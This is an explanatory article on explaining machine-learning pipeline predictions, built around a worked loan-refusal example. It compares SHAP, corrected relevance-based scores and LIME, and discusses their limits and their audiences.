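# Explaining the Predictions of Machine Learning Pipelines: Methods, Tools and Records

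## What it means to explain a pipeline's prediction

A machine learning model is a formula or program whose settings a computer fits to past examples so that it can make predictions about new ones. Lenders use such models to estimate who will repay, and hospitals use them to estimate who is likely to fall ill. The model is usually one part of a pipeline, the sequence of steps that prepares raw data, passes it to one or more models and produces a score or a decision. Explaining a prediction means accounting for how the whole pipeline arrived at its result. The field that develops methods for doing this is called explainable AI, or XAI. According to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), the field became a formal research enterprise with a 2016 programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, and the data protection law that the European Union adopted that year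 gave companies a legal motive to take it up.

Researchers have never agreed on what "interpretable" and "explainable" mean. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), which proposes a common framework for explanation methods, reports that some researchers think a model with transparent workings explains itself, others think such a model may still fail to yield a valid explanation, and the rest use the two words as synonyms. Official definitions differ too. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper on financial regulation, quotes US agencies that define explainability as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs", while the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, asks whether the people affected can understand how the outcome came about. A lender that explained its decisions in algebra could meet the US definition but fail the OECD's because applicants couldn't follow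 the explanation.

### From raw records to a refusal

Suppose a person applies for a loan. The lender begins with raw records: an application form, proof of income, a list of existing debts and a payment history. An explanation at this stage should cover where each figure came from and whether it concerns this applicant. Software then cleans the records by merging duplicate entries, dropping impossible values and filling gaps. If the applicant left the income box empty and the software filled in a typical figure, every later step will use that guess as if it were a fact, and someone who studies only the model won't know it was a guess.

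Encoding turns the cleaned records into features, the quantities the model receives. The loan example used from here on has three features, each coded 0 or 1: low income (I), high debt (D) and missed payment (M). Even this coding needs a reason, because the lender has to choose a cutoff for low income, and an applicant just under it gets the same 1 as an applicant who earns nothing.

The model combines the features into a risk score, and the lender refuses credit if the score reaches a threshold of 50. In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) distinguish predicting default from refusing credit. A lender weighs the estimated risk against costs and benefits, and may well lend to a risky applicant if the interest rate is high enough. The lender chose the threshold, so nothing about the applicant explains why it is 50 rather than 65.

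In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) criticise most explanation methods for addressing only the model's output. They also want explanations of the data, the set-up of the analysis, the learning process, the model's quality, and how all this reaches the user. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) propose a framework that covers a longer period, from commissioning, when an organisation defines the problem and buys or orders a system, to the audits that follow a decision. Under this framework, reviewers can examine the choice to score applicants at all, as well as how the scores are calculated.

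An "explanation" of a credit score could mean several things. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) lists a notice that the lender used AI, an overview of where the system fits in the lender's process, the input data, the effect of those data in general or in this case, the name of the algorithm, and the full set of formulas. Górski thinks the first and last are useless to a consumer. This seems right, because a notice that AI was involved tells an applicant almost nothing, and most applicants would learn little more from the formulas.

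### The loan example and its two models

Model A computes risk as follows:

risk = 10 + 20I + 15D + 10M + 15ID

The last term is an interaction, which adds 15 points only when low income and high debt occur together. The applicant has all three problems, so the risk is 10 + 20 + 15 + 10 + 15 = 70, and the lender refuses. A reference applicant with none of them has a risk of 10 and gets the loan. Much of the work on explanation consists of dividing the 60-point difference between two such applicants among the features. Researchers call each feature's share an attribution and often compute it with Shapley values, which come from game theory.

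Even in this small case, the score and the decision need different explanations. The missed payment explains part of the score, but without it the risk would fall only from 70 to 60, and the lender would still refuse. Fernández-Loría and colleagues make the general point that a feature with a large weight in a prediction may have no effect on the decision that follows.

Now for the population. Half of its members have both low income and high debt, and half have neither. A quarter have missed a payment, independently of the rest. A second model, B, ignores debt altogether:

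risk = 10 + 50I + 10M

| Low income (I) | High debt (D) | Missed payment (M) | Share of population | Risk under A | Risk under B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 37.5% | 10 | 10 | Grant |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 12.5% | 20 | 20 | Grant |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 37.5% | 60 | 60 | Refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 12.5% | 70 | 70 | Refuse |

The two models give every member of this population the same score. I and D always have the same value here, and their product ID also equals I, so the terms 20I + 15D + 15ID in model A add up to 50I, as in model B. No test on people from this population, however large, could distinguish the two models.

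Models A and B give different risk scores only for people who do not occur in the population. Someone with low income, no high debt and no missed payment scores 30 under A and 60 under B, so A leads to a loan and B to a refusal. Someone with high debt and sufficient income scores 25 under A and 10 under B, and both models lead to a loan.

A and B are less contrived than they look. They are rival models, which predict about equally well on the same task but work differently. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, and *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) reports that it occurs in a wide variety of datasets. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, use the term "decision-basis multiplicity" for the case where models predict the same class for the same input on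 different grounds. They trained pools of 100 neural networks, varying one source of randomness at a time, and compared the features that four attribution methods picked out when two networks agreed on a prediction. On tabular data, changing only the random starting weights generally produced the least overlap between those features. The measurement depends on the attribution methods, which have faults of their own, so it is indirect evidence about how the networks work.

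### Three meanings of "why?"

A loan applicant who asks why they were refused may be asking what the model computed, what is true of the world, or why the lender decided as it did. People often treat these as one question, but the answers can differ.

A model's formula determines what it computed. Under model A, high debt added 15 points to the applicant's risk directly and another 15 in combination with low income. Under model B, it added nothing. Each statement is correct about its own model, even if that model is a poor one. In *Shapley Values and the Reason for Explanation*, a talk to US insurance regulators, Sheh (2026) says that an explanation which reflects the model but makes no sense in reality is a good explanation of a potentially bad model.

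Neither formula shows whether high debt makes people default. The population doesn't show it either, because nobody in it has high debt without low income. Richer data would help, but a model's use of a feature would still prove little about borrowers. Afroogh and colleagues give the example of a default model in which age ranks as important although it does not predict default. The model may use age to remove age-related variation from other features that do predict default. The ranking describes the model accurately, but an analyst who reads it as a fact about borrowers will wrongly conclude that age predicts default.

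Which of these questions matters depends on the purpose. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) contrasts a bank's refusal with a search for the genes that determine how a cancer responds to a drug. The applicant wants to know about the model the bank uses. The biologist wants to know about the biology and has little interest in any particular model, since many could represent the same data equally well.

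*Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) brings out a complication in lending: the bank's model is itself part of the world, because the bank uses it to decide who gets a loan. An applicant can therefore learn something about how to get credit from an accurate account of the model, but not necessarily how to become better able to repay. Under model A, clearing the high debt would cut the applicant's risk from 70 to 40 and secure the loan, whether or not debt affects repayment.

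Explaining the lender's decision involves more than explaining the model, because somebody also chose to adopt model A, set the threshold at 50 and accept low income as a ground for refusal. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, distinguish explanations, which are the actual reasons for a decision, from justifications, which are good reasons for it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) uses "justification" more broadly, to mean the case for using a model on a whole population. That case rests on the model's track record and on considerations such as fairness, so an account of a single refusal cannot supply it.

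Górski argues that consumers need justification far more than technical detail. Nobody expects a judge to describe how neurons fired to produce a verdict, but a judge who relies on an expert witness cannot justify the verdict just by saying that the expert testified. A bank that relies on a credit score is in the same position. The analogy is good, but it leaves out the requirement that a justification reflect what the model computed, a gap that Freiesleben and König would not accept. Without that requirement, a lender could cite any reason. A lender that runs model B, for example, could write to the applicant, "Your debts are too high." Most people would find that reason sensible and persuasive, but it is false, because debt played no part in the refusal.

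*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) describes how US courts judge a public agency on the grounds it gave when it acted, and treat reasons that appear later with suspicion. The rule does not bind private lenders, but the concern behind it applies to them too, because a reader cannot tell an accurate account written afterwards from a rationalisation. Brandes also finds that organisations tend to keep the inputs and outcome of a decision but lose the step between them. Of 25 statements that online platforms filed to explain why they had restricted content, 18 contained no free text on why the item fell under the rule applied. The sample is small, and a language model coded the statements with Brandes checking its work, so the figure shows that the gap exists but is weak evidence of how common it is.

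### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation accounts for one prediction, and a global explanation accounts for a model's behaviour over many. For example, "Your risk was 70 because you had all three problems" is local, while "A missed payment adds 10 points for everyone and never leads to refusal by itself" is global. The two can differ on which factor matters most. In Górski's example, income carries half the weight in a model overall, but credit history decided the result for one person.

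The other basic distinction is where the explanation comes from. Models A and B are interpretable models because each formula is short enough to serve as its own explanation, at least for a reader comfortable with a little algebra. A large neural network's formula is too long for that, so its users rely on post-hoc explanations, which a separate method computes after training, often by changing the inputs and observing the output.

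Afroogh and colleagues think the post-hoc approach contains a paradox. If a simpler stand-in matched the original model completely, the original would no longer be opaque and nobody would need the stand-in. They conclude that every post-hoc explanation must either be unfaithful or have unknown fidelity, where fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. This conclusion is too strong. In reply to a similar charge, Freiesleben and König argue that any simple explanation leaves things out but can still be accurate about the aspect it describes. For example, "Without the missed payment the lender would still have refused" describes a tiny part of model A, and it is exactly true.

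Sheh's worry is harder to dismiss. A post-hoc method aims only to give an explanation consistent with the system's visible behavior, and an outsider usually cannot tell such an explanation from one that reflects the real process. In the loan example, an outsider who saw every score in the population could explain all of them by income and debt together, or by income without debt, but could not know which explanation was right.

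### Who needs what

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) sorts the audiences for explanations by what they know and what they are trying to do. Developers know the technology well but the business less well. They want to find faults and improve the model, so they need technical detail and an account of how the model behaves in general. In the loan example, a developer would want to know that model B no longer uses debt, since that might be a sensible simplification or the result of a broken data feed.

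Validators check the developers' work. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that guidelines for banks require validators to be independent of the people who built the model, and to judge whether it is sound and suits its purpose. A good validator would ask about the applicant with low income and no high debt. The lender has never met such an applicant, and A and B treat them differently. Freiesleben and König warn that models with equally good test results tend to disagree on such cases.

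Decision-makers such as loan officers know their field but usually not statistics, and they need to know when to rely on a score and when to overrule it. Paterakis and colleagues describe how engineers hand over a ranked list of influential features and consider the matter explained, while the people who must act on it want to know why one feature outranks another, what would happen if something changed, and whether the data are trustworthy in all conditions.

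Regulators ask for documents and formal evidence so that they can hold the institution to account. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) points out that this formality can conflict with the simplicity that users want and the efficiency that developers want. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that some supervisors now worry that very strict demands for explanation would block useful innovation.

Applicants generally have the least technical knowledge and the most at stake. They may want to understand why they were refused a loan, contest the refusal, or find out what would get them a loan next time, and one explanation may not serve all three purposes. Freiesleben and König use age to show how these purposes conflict. Age doesn't help an applicant who wants to know what to change, since nobody can become younger, but it may be the most important thing the lender could disclose to an applicant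 who suspects discrimination.

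## Dividing a prediction among its features: Shapley values and SHAP

Under model A, the 60 points that separate the applicant from the reference applicant must be divided among low income, high debt and the missed payment. The missed payment gets 10 points, because it adds 10 whatever the applicant's income and debt are. Income and debt are harder to separate, because 15 of the points appear only when low income and high debt occur together, and the formula gives no reason to assign those points to one rather than the other.

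The mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved this kind of problem in 1953, when he worked out how to divide the earnings of a team whose members earn more together than they would apart. Researchers began to apply his solution to machine learning in the 2000s. Its use spread after 2017, when Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a framework and a widely used software tool.

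### The formula and its axioms

Here the features are the team members. A coalition S is a set of features whose values count as known, and v(S) is the model's output when only those features are known. For now, the unknown ones take the reference applicant's values, so v for low income alone is 30, the score of someone with low income and no other problem. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

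where d is the number of features, |S| is the number in the coalition, and the sum runs over every coalition that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in the output when feature i joins the coalition. The first is the fraction of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. The formula therefore amounts to adding the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each one contributes.

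| Order of adding features | Low income | High debt | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, payment | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Income, payment, debt | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Debt, income, payment | 35 | 15 | 10 |
| Debt, payment, income | 35 | 15 | 10 |
| Payment, income, debt | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Payment, debt, income | 35 | 15 | 10 |
| **Average** | **27.5** | **22.5** | **10** |

The 15 interaction points go to whichever of income and debt comes second. Each comes second in half of the orders, so each gets 7.5 points on average.

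Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions, or axioms. Under efficiency, the values add up to the whole gap, here 60. Under symmetry, two features that contribute equally to every coalition get equal values. A dummy feature, one that never changes a coalition's output, gets 0. Under additivity, the values for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate values. These axioms give the values in the loan example without the table. The terms 20I, 15D and 10M each involve one feature, so that feature gets all the points. Income and debt enter the term 15ID in the same way, so symmetry splits it evenly. Adding up each feature's points gives 27.5, 22.5 and 10 again.

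The even split is still a convention, required by the axioms rather than by any fact about lending. A lender who believes that debt is dangerous only to people on low incomes might want to attribute the whole interaction to income, which the axioms don't allow.

Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper contains a small error in its version of this formula. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) gives an example with three features, one of which is already missing from the case to be explained. The 2017 formula yields values of 1/2, 1/2 and 0, which sum to 1, although the prediction is 2. This happens because it uses the weights for three features when only two are present. The formula above does not have this error, which could mislead programmers who work from the original paper but does not affect the theory.

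### Three ways to compute the values

Three features form eight coalitions, but 30 features form more than a billion, and computing v for a single coalition can take many runs of the model. Practical methods therefore avoid computing v for every coalition.

KernelSHAP turns the problem into a regression. Like LIME, an earlier method that fits a simple model around one prediction, it looks for a simple stand-in for the original. The stand-in is a sum, g(S) = v(∅) + Σφᵢ over the features in S, where v(∅) is the output when no feature is known. KernelSHAP picks the φ values that minimise

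Σ π(S) × [ v(S) − g(S) ]², with π(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d,|S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ]

where C(d,|S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. The stand-in must also match the model exactly when all the features are known. The weights π favour very small and very large coalitions, which show most clearly what a feature does alone or on top of everything else. With ten features, a coalition of one carries 70 times the weight of a coalition of five.

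With three features all the weights are equal, and the regression is short enough to do by hand. Low income alone adds 20 points to the reference score, so its error is φ(income) − 20. Debt and the missed payment together add 25. Since the three values must sum to 60, the error for that coalition is 35 − φ(income). The sum of the two squared errors is smallest when φ(income) is 27.5, midway between 20 and 35. In the same way, the value for debt is 22.5, midway between 15 and 30. Both errors for the missed payment are zero at 10, so that is its value.

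Using every coalition gives the exact Shapley values. KernelSHAP normally uses a random sample of coalitions, so two runs on the same applicant can give different values.

TreeSHAP works only on decision trees and sums of trees, but it needs no sampling. A tree sends each case through a series of splits to a leaf, which holds a score. Suppose the applicant and one reference applicant go down a tree. At a split where they go the same way, the feature makes no difference. Where they go different ways, a coalition follows the applicant's branch if it contains the feature and the reference applicant's branch if it doesn't. To reach a given leaf, a coalition must therefore contain p particular features and lack n others. A leaf with score w adds w(p − 1)!n!/(p + n)! to the value of each required feature and subtracts w·p!(n − 1)!/(p + n)! from the value of each forbidden one.

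If we ignore the missed payment, model A becomes a tree with four leaves: 10 for neither problem, 30 for low income only, 25 for high debt only and 60 for both. The leaves at 60 and 30 add 30 and 15 to the Shapley value of low income, and the leaves at 25 and 10 subtract 12.5 and 5, which gives 27.5. Working leaf by leaf saves nothing in a tree this small. But a leaf six splits deep involves at most six features, even if the model has hundreds, so the work grows with the number of leaves instead of the number of coalitions. TreeSHAP also has a version that needs no separate background data. At a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that went that way.

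KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP compute Shapley values from scratch for every applicant. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) instead train a second model to predict a case's Shapley values. Training minimises KernelSHAP's weighted error averaged over many cases, with the outputs forced to add up to the gap between the prediction and the baseline. The trained model then explains a new case in a single pass, within milliseconds. The team built it to compare eight versions of Shapley values on equal terms in a study with fraud analysts, and reports that its results stay close to those of long KernelSHAP runs. It best reproduced the version with a baseline of zeros, where its top feature matched KernelSHAP's about 90% of the time. That may be accurate enough for a chart on an analyst's screen, but a lender that used such an estimator to pick the main reason for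 each refusal would, at that rate, name the wrong one in about one letter in ten.

### What "absent" means

So far, an absent feature has taken its value from one reference applicant. More often, analysts compare the applicant with a whole population, called the background data. The average risk in the loan population is 37.5, so the gap to explain shrinks from 60 to 32.5. Analysts can then fill in an absent feature in two main ways, which give different answers.

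One way is to draw the absent features from the population without regard to the known ones. If only low income is known, half of the draws have high debt and half don't. Knowing about low income then raises model A's expected risk score from 37.5 to 47.5, or by 10. If high debt is already known, low income raises the score from 45 to 62.5, or by 17.5. The average of the two increases is 13.75.

Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022) prove in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* that values of this kind are averages over comparisons with one person at a time, which makes them easier to interpret. Half of the population has neither low income nor high debt, and compared with those people, the applicant's income gets 27.5 points, as before. The other half has low income, like the applicant, so compared with them, the applicant's income gets 0. The average is again 13.75.

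The other way is to condition on the known features by drawing only from people who match the applicant on them. In this population, everyone with low income also has high debt. Learning that the applicant has low income raises the expected score by 25 points to 62.5, and learning about the debt afterward adds nothing. If the debt came first, it would get the 25 points instead. Each feature therefore gets 12.5 points. The result is the same for both models because the reasoning doesn't use either model's formula.

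| Comparison | Model A: income, debt, payment | Model B: income, debt, payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference applicant | 27.5, 22.5, 10 | 50, 0, 10 | 60 |
| Population, filled in independently | 13.75, 11.25, 7.5 | 25, 0, 7.5 | 32.5 |
| Population, conditioned on known features | 12.5, 12.5, 7.5 | 12.5, 12.5, 7.5 | 32.5 |

Model B has no debt term, yet conditioning gives debt 12.5 points. This does not violate the dummy axiom, which applies to v. Under conditioning, v changes when debt becomes known, because debt carries information about income.

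Smaller choices also change the values. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues list a variant that draws every absent feature separately, which breaks the link between income and debt even when both are absent. Under model A this gives 15.6, 13.1 and 7.5. The total is no longer 32.5, because the average score is 33.75 when the features are drawn this way. If a report presents "SHAP values" without noting the method, readers cannot tell which of these sets of numbers they are seeing.

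### True to the model or true to the data

The 2020 paper that contrasted a bank's refusal with a search for cancer genes called independent filling "true to the model" and conditioning "true to the data". According to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), SHAP's original definition conditioned on the known features. Later work favoured independent filling for its causal interpretation, and the most common open-source packages now use it.

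The case for independent filling is strong when someone has to answer for a decision, because conditioning can give false reasons. Under model B, it would wrongly indicate that debt counted against the applicant. Conditioning is also hard to do well with many features. The calculation is simple with three yes/no features, but with 50, very few people match the applicant on any large subset of them, so the analyst has to estimate what the data don't show.

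However, independent filling scores applicants who don't exist. Model A's 13.75 and 11.25 depend on its scores for applicants with low income or high debt but not both, and the population contains no such applicants. If the lender replaced A with B, nobody's score would change, but income's share would go from 13.75 to 25 and debt's from 11.25 to 0. The attributions reflect a real difference between the formulas, but the lender has no data to check either one where they differ. If the model behaves oddly on these nonexistent applicants, that also affects the explanations for real ones.

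Conditioning avoids that problem, but it measures something different, namely how much each fact about a person would help someone guess the score. A reviewer may want this if they suspect that income is a proxy for something the lender left out of the model. For the refused applicant, independent filling seems better because it never assigns points to an input that the model ignores. Whoever presents the result should add that the division between income and debt depends on cases nobody has seen.

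### The 74-year-old man

Even after settling how to fill in absent features, an analyst has to choose a population to compare against. Chen, Lundberg and Lee trained a neural network on NHANES I, a US health survey, to predict death within 15 years, and explained its prediction for a 74-year-old man. When they compared him with everyone in the survey, his age and sex got most of the credit, because the survey includes many women and younger people. When they explained the same prediction by comparing him only with older men, sex got no credit, age got less and physical activity got much more.

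An epidemiologist would rarely compare a man of 74 with the general population, so the second explanation is probably more useful. Chen and colleagues recommend forming comparison groups by clustering people on meaningful traits that they cannot change, such as age and sex. They also tested whether the resulting attributions were better by replacing features, in order of importance, with the average for older men and measuring how the prediction changed. The attributions based on older men did much better, but the test was likely to favour them because it also used older men for comparison. The result therefore mainly confirms that these attributions are suited to comparisons with older men.

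The same choice of comparison group can make the explanation misleading in the loan example. If we compare the applicant only with people who have low income and high debt, whose average risk is 62.5, income and debt get 0 points each and the missed payment gets all 7.5. These numbers are correct, but an applicant who saw them would conclude that the missed payment alone led to the refusal, even though the lender refuses everyone in that group, with or without a missed payment.

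A single reference case has its own bias, because any feature on which it matches the applicant gets no credit. Chen and colleagues found that when they explained an image classifier by comparing images with an all-black one, dark pixels got little credit even where they mattered to the picture. When they averaged over 1,000 random training images instead, the dark pixels got a large share.

### When exact values mislead

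The computer scientist Joao Marques-Silva and his colleagues make a more radical criticism. They argue that SHAP values can mislead even when computed exactly, because v is the wrong quantity to divide among the features.

The group starts from logic. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if holding them at their present values guarantees that prediction, whatever the other features do. A feature is relevant if it belongs to some sufficient set that has no member to spare. Otherwise it is irrelevant. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, apply this to a function of two yes/no features:

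| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The case to explain is the last row. When feature 1 is 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of feature 2, so feature 1 is relevant and feature 2 is irrelevant. To compute the SHAP values, we treat all four rows as equally likely. The expected output is then 0.75 with neither feature known, 1 with only feature 1 known, 1.25 with only feature 2 known and 1 with both known. Feature 1 contributes 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 if it comes first and 1 − 1.25 = −0.25 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 0. Feature 2 contributes 1.25 − 0.75 = 0.5 if it comes first and 1 − 1 = 0 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0.25. SHAP therefore attributes the whole difference between the output and the expected output to the irrelevant feature, even though feature 1 alone guarantees the output.

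Changing the background data doesn't fix this. With the first row as the only reference, feature 1 gets 0.5 and feature 2 gets 1. The mismatch can also be arbitrarily large. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, replace the two outputs in the top rows with 1 − 6α and 1 + 2α. For any nonzero α, feature 1 still gets 0 and feature 2 gets α. They construct similar failures in smooth functions, including ones whose output cannot change faster than a fixed multiple of the change in the input, so the failures don't depend on the sharp jumps in the table.

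Whether a feature is irrelevant depends on what counts as the same output. The 2025 paper sets a tolerance of 0.5 for its example, and 1.5 is exactly 0.5 away from 1. Read literally, that makes feature 2 sufficient by itself and therefore relevant, though any smaller tolerance gives the intended result. The slip affects only the boundary case, but it shows that relevance, like SHAP, needs a setting that somebody has to choose.

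*Explainability is Not a Game*, in *Communications of the ACM*, describes a college that predicts how many extracurricular activities each student will take up. The prediction is always 1 for honours students. Among the rest, it is 7 for arts students from urban households, 4 for other arts students and 0 for everyone else. For an honours student from an urban household who studies science, *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) reports exact SHAP values of 0 for honours status, 0.083 for household and −0.5 for field of study. These values would mislead anyone who asked why the prediction was 1, because honours status alone determines it but gets a value of 0, while the other two features get non-zero values.

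In a July 2026 talk, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Marques-Silva (2026) reported how often this happens across all 65,536 yes/no functions of four yes/no features. In 99.67% of these functions, an irrelevant feature has a nonzero value on at least one of the 16 possible inputs. An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one on at least one input in 61.72% of the functions, and ranks first on at least one input in 1.90%. The rates are lower when counted over the roughly one million pairs of function and input. An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in at most a tenth of these pairs, and ranks first in about one in 630. Real models are not random functions, so the rate in lending or medicine could be higher or lower.

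### Corrected scores and the replies

Marques-Silva's group doesn't blame Shapley's theory, so it keeps his formula and replaces v with a function that is 1 if the coalition is sufficient for the prediction and 0 if it isn't. In the two-feature example, feature 1 then gets a score of 1 and feature 2 gets 0. The group proves that a feature's corrected score is 0 exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

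The correction gives an attractive explanation of why the lender refused the loan. Under model A, low income and high debt together guarantee a refusal but neither does alone, so each gets 1/2 and the missed payment gets 0. Under model B, low income gets 1 and the others get 0. Ordinary SHAP on the risk score gives the missed payment 7.5 or 10 points, which is right for the score but doesn't explain the refusal.

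For some families of models, exact values are quick to compute for ordinary SHAP but not for the corrected version. For complex models, the group's tool, nuSHAP, checks sufficiency only against a sample of cases, which may be the training data. In the loan example, this again gives credit to a feature the model doesn't use. Model B refuses everyone in the population who has high debt, so on that sample high debt alone is sufficient for refusal, and debt gets a corrected score of 1/2 even though the model has no debt term. To give debt its proper score of 0, the sample would have to include people who don't exist, as independent filling does.

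The group also offers sSHAP, a partial fix that needs less computation. It runs the ordinary SHAP software on a yes/no version of the model, which outputs whether the prediction matches the one being explained. On six small decision trees, SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 of 112 cases, and sSHAP never did. However, the trees came from the group's earlier catalogue of failures, and the group says that sSHAP carries no guarantee.

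*The Explanation Game* (2025), which introduced nuSHAP, reports essentially no correlation between nuSHAP's rankings and SHAP's. The figures in the 2026 overview are more mixed. Average agreement on the top features ranges from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for a dataset of iris flowers, where 1 is perfect agreement, and it is low on most of the 11 datasets. But since the two tools measure different things, disagreement alone can't show that SHAP is wrong.

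The best defence of SHAP is that attribution and relevance may be separate measures of importance, in which case a mismatch between them is not a defect. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) records this defence as an objection. The reply is that SHAP can give its largest value to a feature that plays no part in fixing or changing the prediction, although early advocates wrote that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" would get 0.

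The critics are right about the promise, but the promise was ambiguous. In the two-feature example, feature 2 has no influence once feature 1 is known to be 1, but has plenty otherwise. SHAP averages over both situations, so the resulting 0.25 fairly describes how this case came to differ from the average but is a poor guide to what guarantees the output. The college's −0.5 arises in the same way, because learning that a student is a scientist rules out the 4s and 7s and lowers the expected number. The examples show that a feature with a SHAP value of 0 may still have made a difference, and that a feature with a large value may not have decided the outcome. They don't show that SHAP fails to divide a difference from an average among the features.

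Other defences are more general. Létoffé and colleagues quote one based on SHAP's "demonstrated effectiveness", discoveries in leading journals and more than 34,000 citations of the 2017 paper. They answer that popularity cannot establish rigour, and they want researchers to reassess the main conclusions drawn with the tool. *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, a newsletter essay, compares explanation methods to toasters, which are worth having even though they can shock someone who pokes a spoon into them. The comparison is only partly fair, because the reader of a misleading attribution, unlike someone shocked by a toaster, usually has no way to notice that anything is wrong.

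### Neither a causal effect nor advice

Supporters of independent filling describe it as causal, and in a narrow sense it is, because the method sets the model's inputs by hand and observes what happens to the output. Chen and colleagues express the underlying assumption as a causal diagram with arrows from each input to the output and none between inputs. The diagram is accurate for a formula but leaves out effects between a borrower's circumstances, such as low income, which may well be the cause of the high debt. If a better job also let the applicant pay off the debt, the score under model A would fall by 50 points, which income's attribution of 27.5 does not reflect.

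Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that fixing the mathematical problems of Shapley values creates further complications, such as the need for causal reasoning. They also doubt that the values suit what people want from an explanation. The loan example supports both points, since no choice of background data could show whether income drives debt.

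An attribution isn't even the effect of changing one input to the model. Under model A, removing low income alone cuts the risk by 35 points, but its attribution is 27.5. Removing high debt alone cuts the risk by 30 points, but its attribution is 22.5. Either change removes the whole interaction, whereas the Shapley values split it equally between the two features. The effects of the three separate changes add up to 75 points, more than the 60 to be explained.

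The points also don't show which change would reverse the decision. Under model A, an applicant who acted on the 10 points against the missed payment would still be refused. The points could be more misleading under model B. If the lender's software conditions on known features, the explanation will give income and debt equal weight. An applicant who then pays off the debt, because it is the one they can change, and applies again will get the same score of 70.

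## Local surrogates, shuffled features and changed inputs

Several other methods are more direct than Shapley values. They alter some inputs, rerun the model and record how the output changes. The results depend on which inputs the analyst alters and by how much. In the loan example, many of the altered inputs describe people who don't exist.

### LIME and the size of the neighbourhood

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) as a way to explain one prediction of any model. The software generates variations on the case, scores each one with the original model, and fits a simpler model to those scores, giving more weight to the variations closest to the case. The simpler model, or local surrogate, is usually linear, and its coefficients are the explanation. LIME chooses the surrogate g that minimises

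Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]² + Ω(g)

where f is the original model, π(z) is the weight of variation z, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues use the penalty to cap the number of features in the explanation.

KernelSHAP minimises a similar sum, but it must use particular weights to recover Shapley values. LIME's weights depend on a choice about what counts as nearby. Its standard software for tables sets the weight to exp(−k/2ν²), where k is the number of features on which a variation differs from the case and ν is a setting called the kernel width.

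Suppose LIME explains the applicant's score under model A using all eight input combinations equally often. With a very large width they all get the same weight, and the surrogate is

risk ≈ 6.25 + 27.5I + 22.5D + 10M

As the width shrinks and only the nearest cases count, income's coefficient rises from 27.5 towards 35. Low income adds 20 points to the risk of someone without high debt and 35 to the risk of someone with it, so the coefficient is 20 + 15q, where q is the weighted share of variations that have high debt. With equal weights q is 1/2, and it approaches 1 as the width shrinks because the applicant has high debt. Both values are correct, but 27.5 is the average effect of low income across the equally weighted variations, while 35 is its effect for someone with high debt.

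The default width gives an answer near the 27.5 end. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) gives the default for d features as √(0.75d), while *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) gives it as 0.75√d. Income's coefficient is 28.3 under the first formula and 28.6 under the second. Under either formula, a variation that differs from the applicant on every feature keeps at least 40% of the full weight, which is a broad definition of "local". Very small widths are also a problem because the software penalises large coefficients, and once the other weights become tiny, this penalty shrinks every coefficient towards zero.

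By default, LIME divides each numerical feature into four bands with equal shares of the data, and the surrogate uses only whether a variation falls in the same band as the case. Two applicants in the same bands therefore get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model scores them differently. Garreau and von Luxburg also explained a linear model at a point in the middle of the data. With four bands the coefficients were clearly different from zero, but with five nearly all of them were about zero, because the middle band is halfway between the bands above and below it. A lender whose model relies heavily on income could therefore tell an applicant with a middling income that income didn't matter. In another test, on wine data, the sign of a coefficient changed with the kernel width.

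The same analysis shows that for a linear model, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the model's own, and a feature the model does not use gets a coefficient of zero. Debt therefore gets zero under model B at any width.

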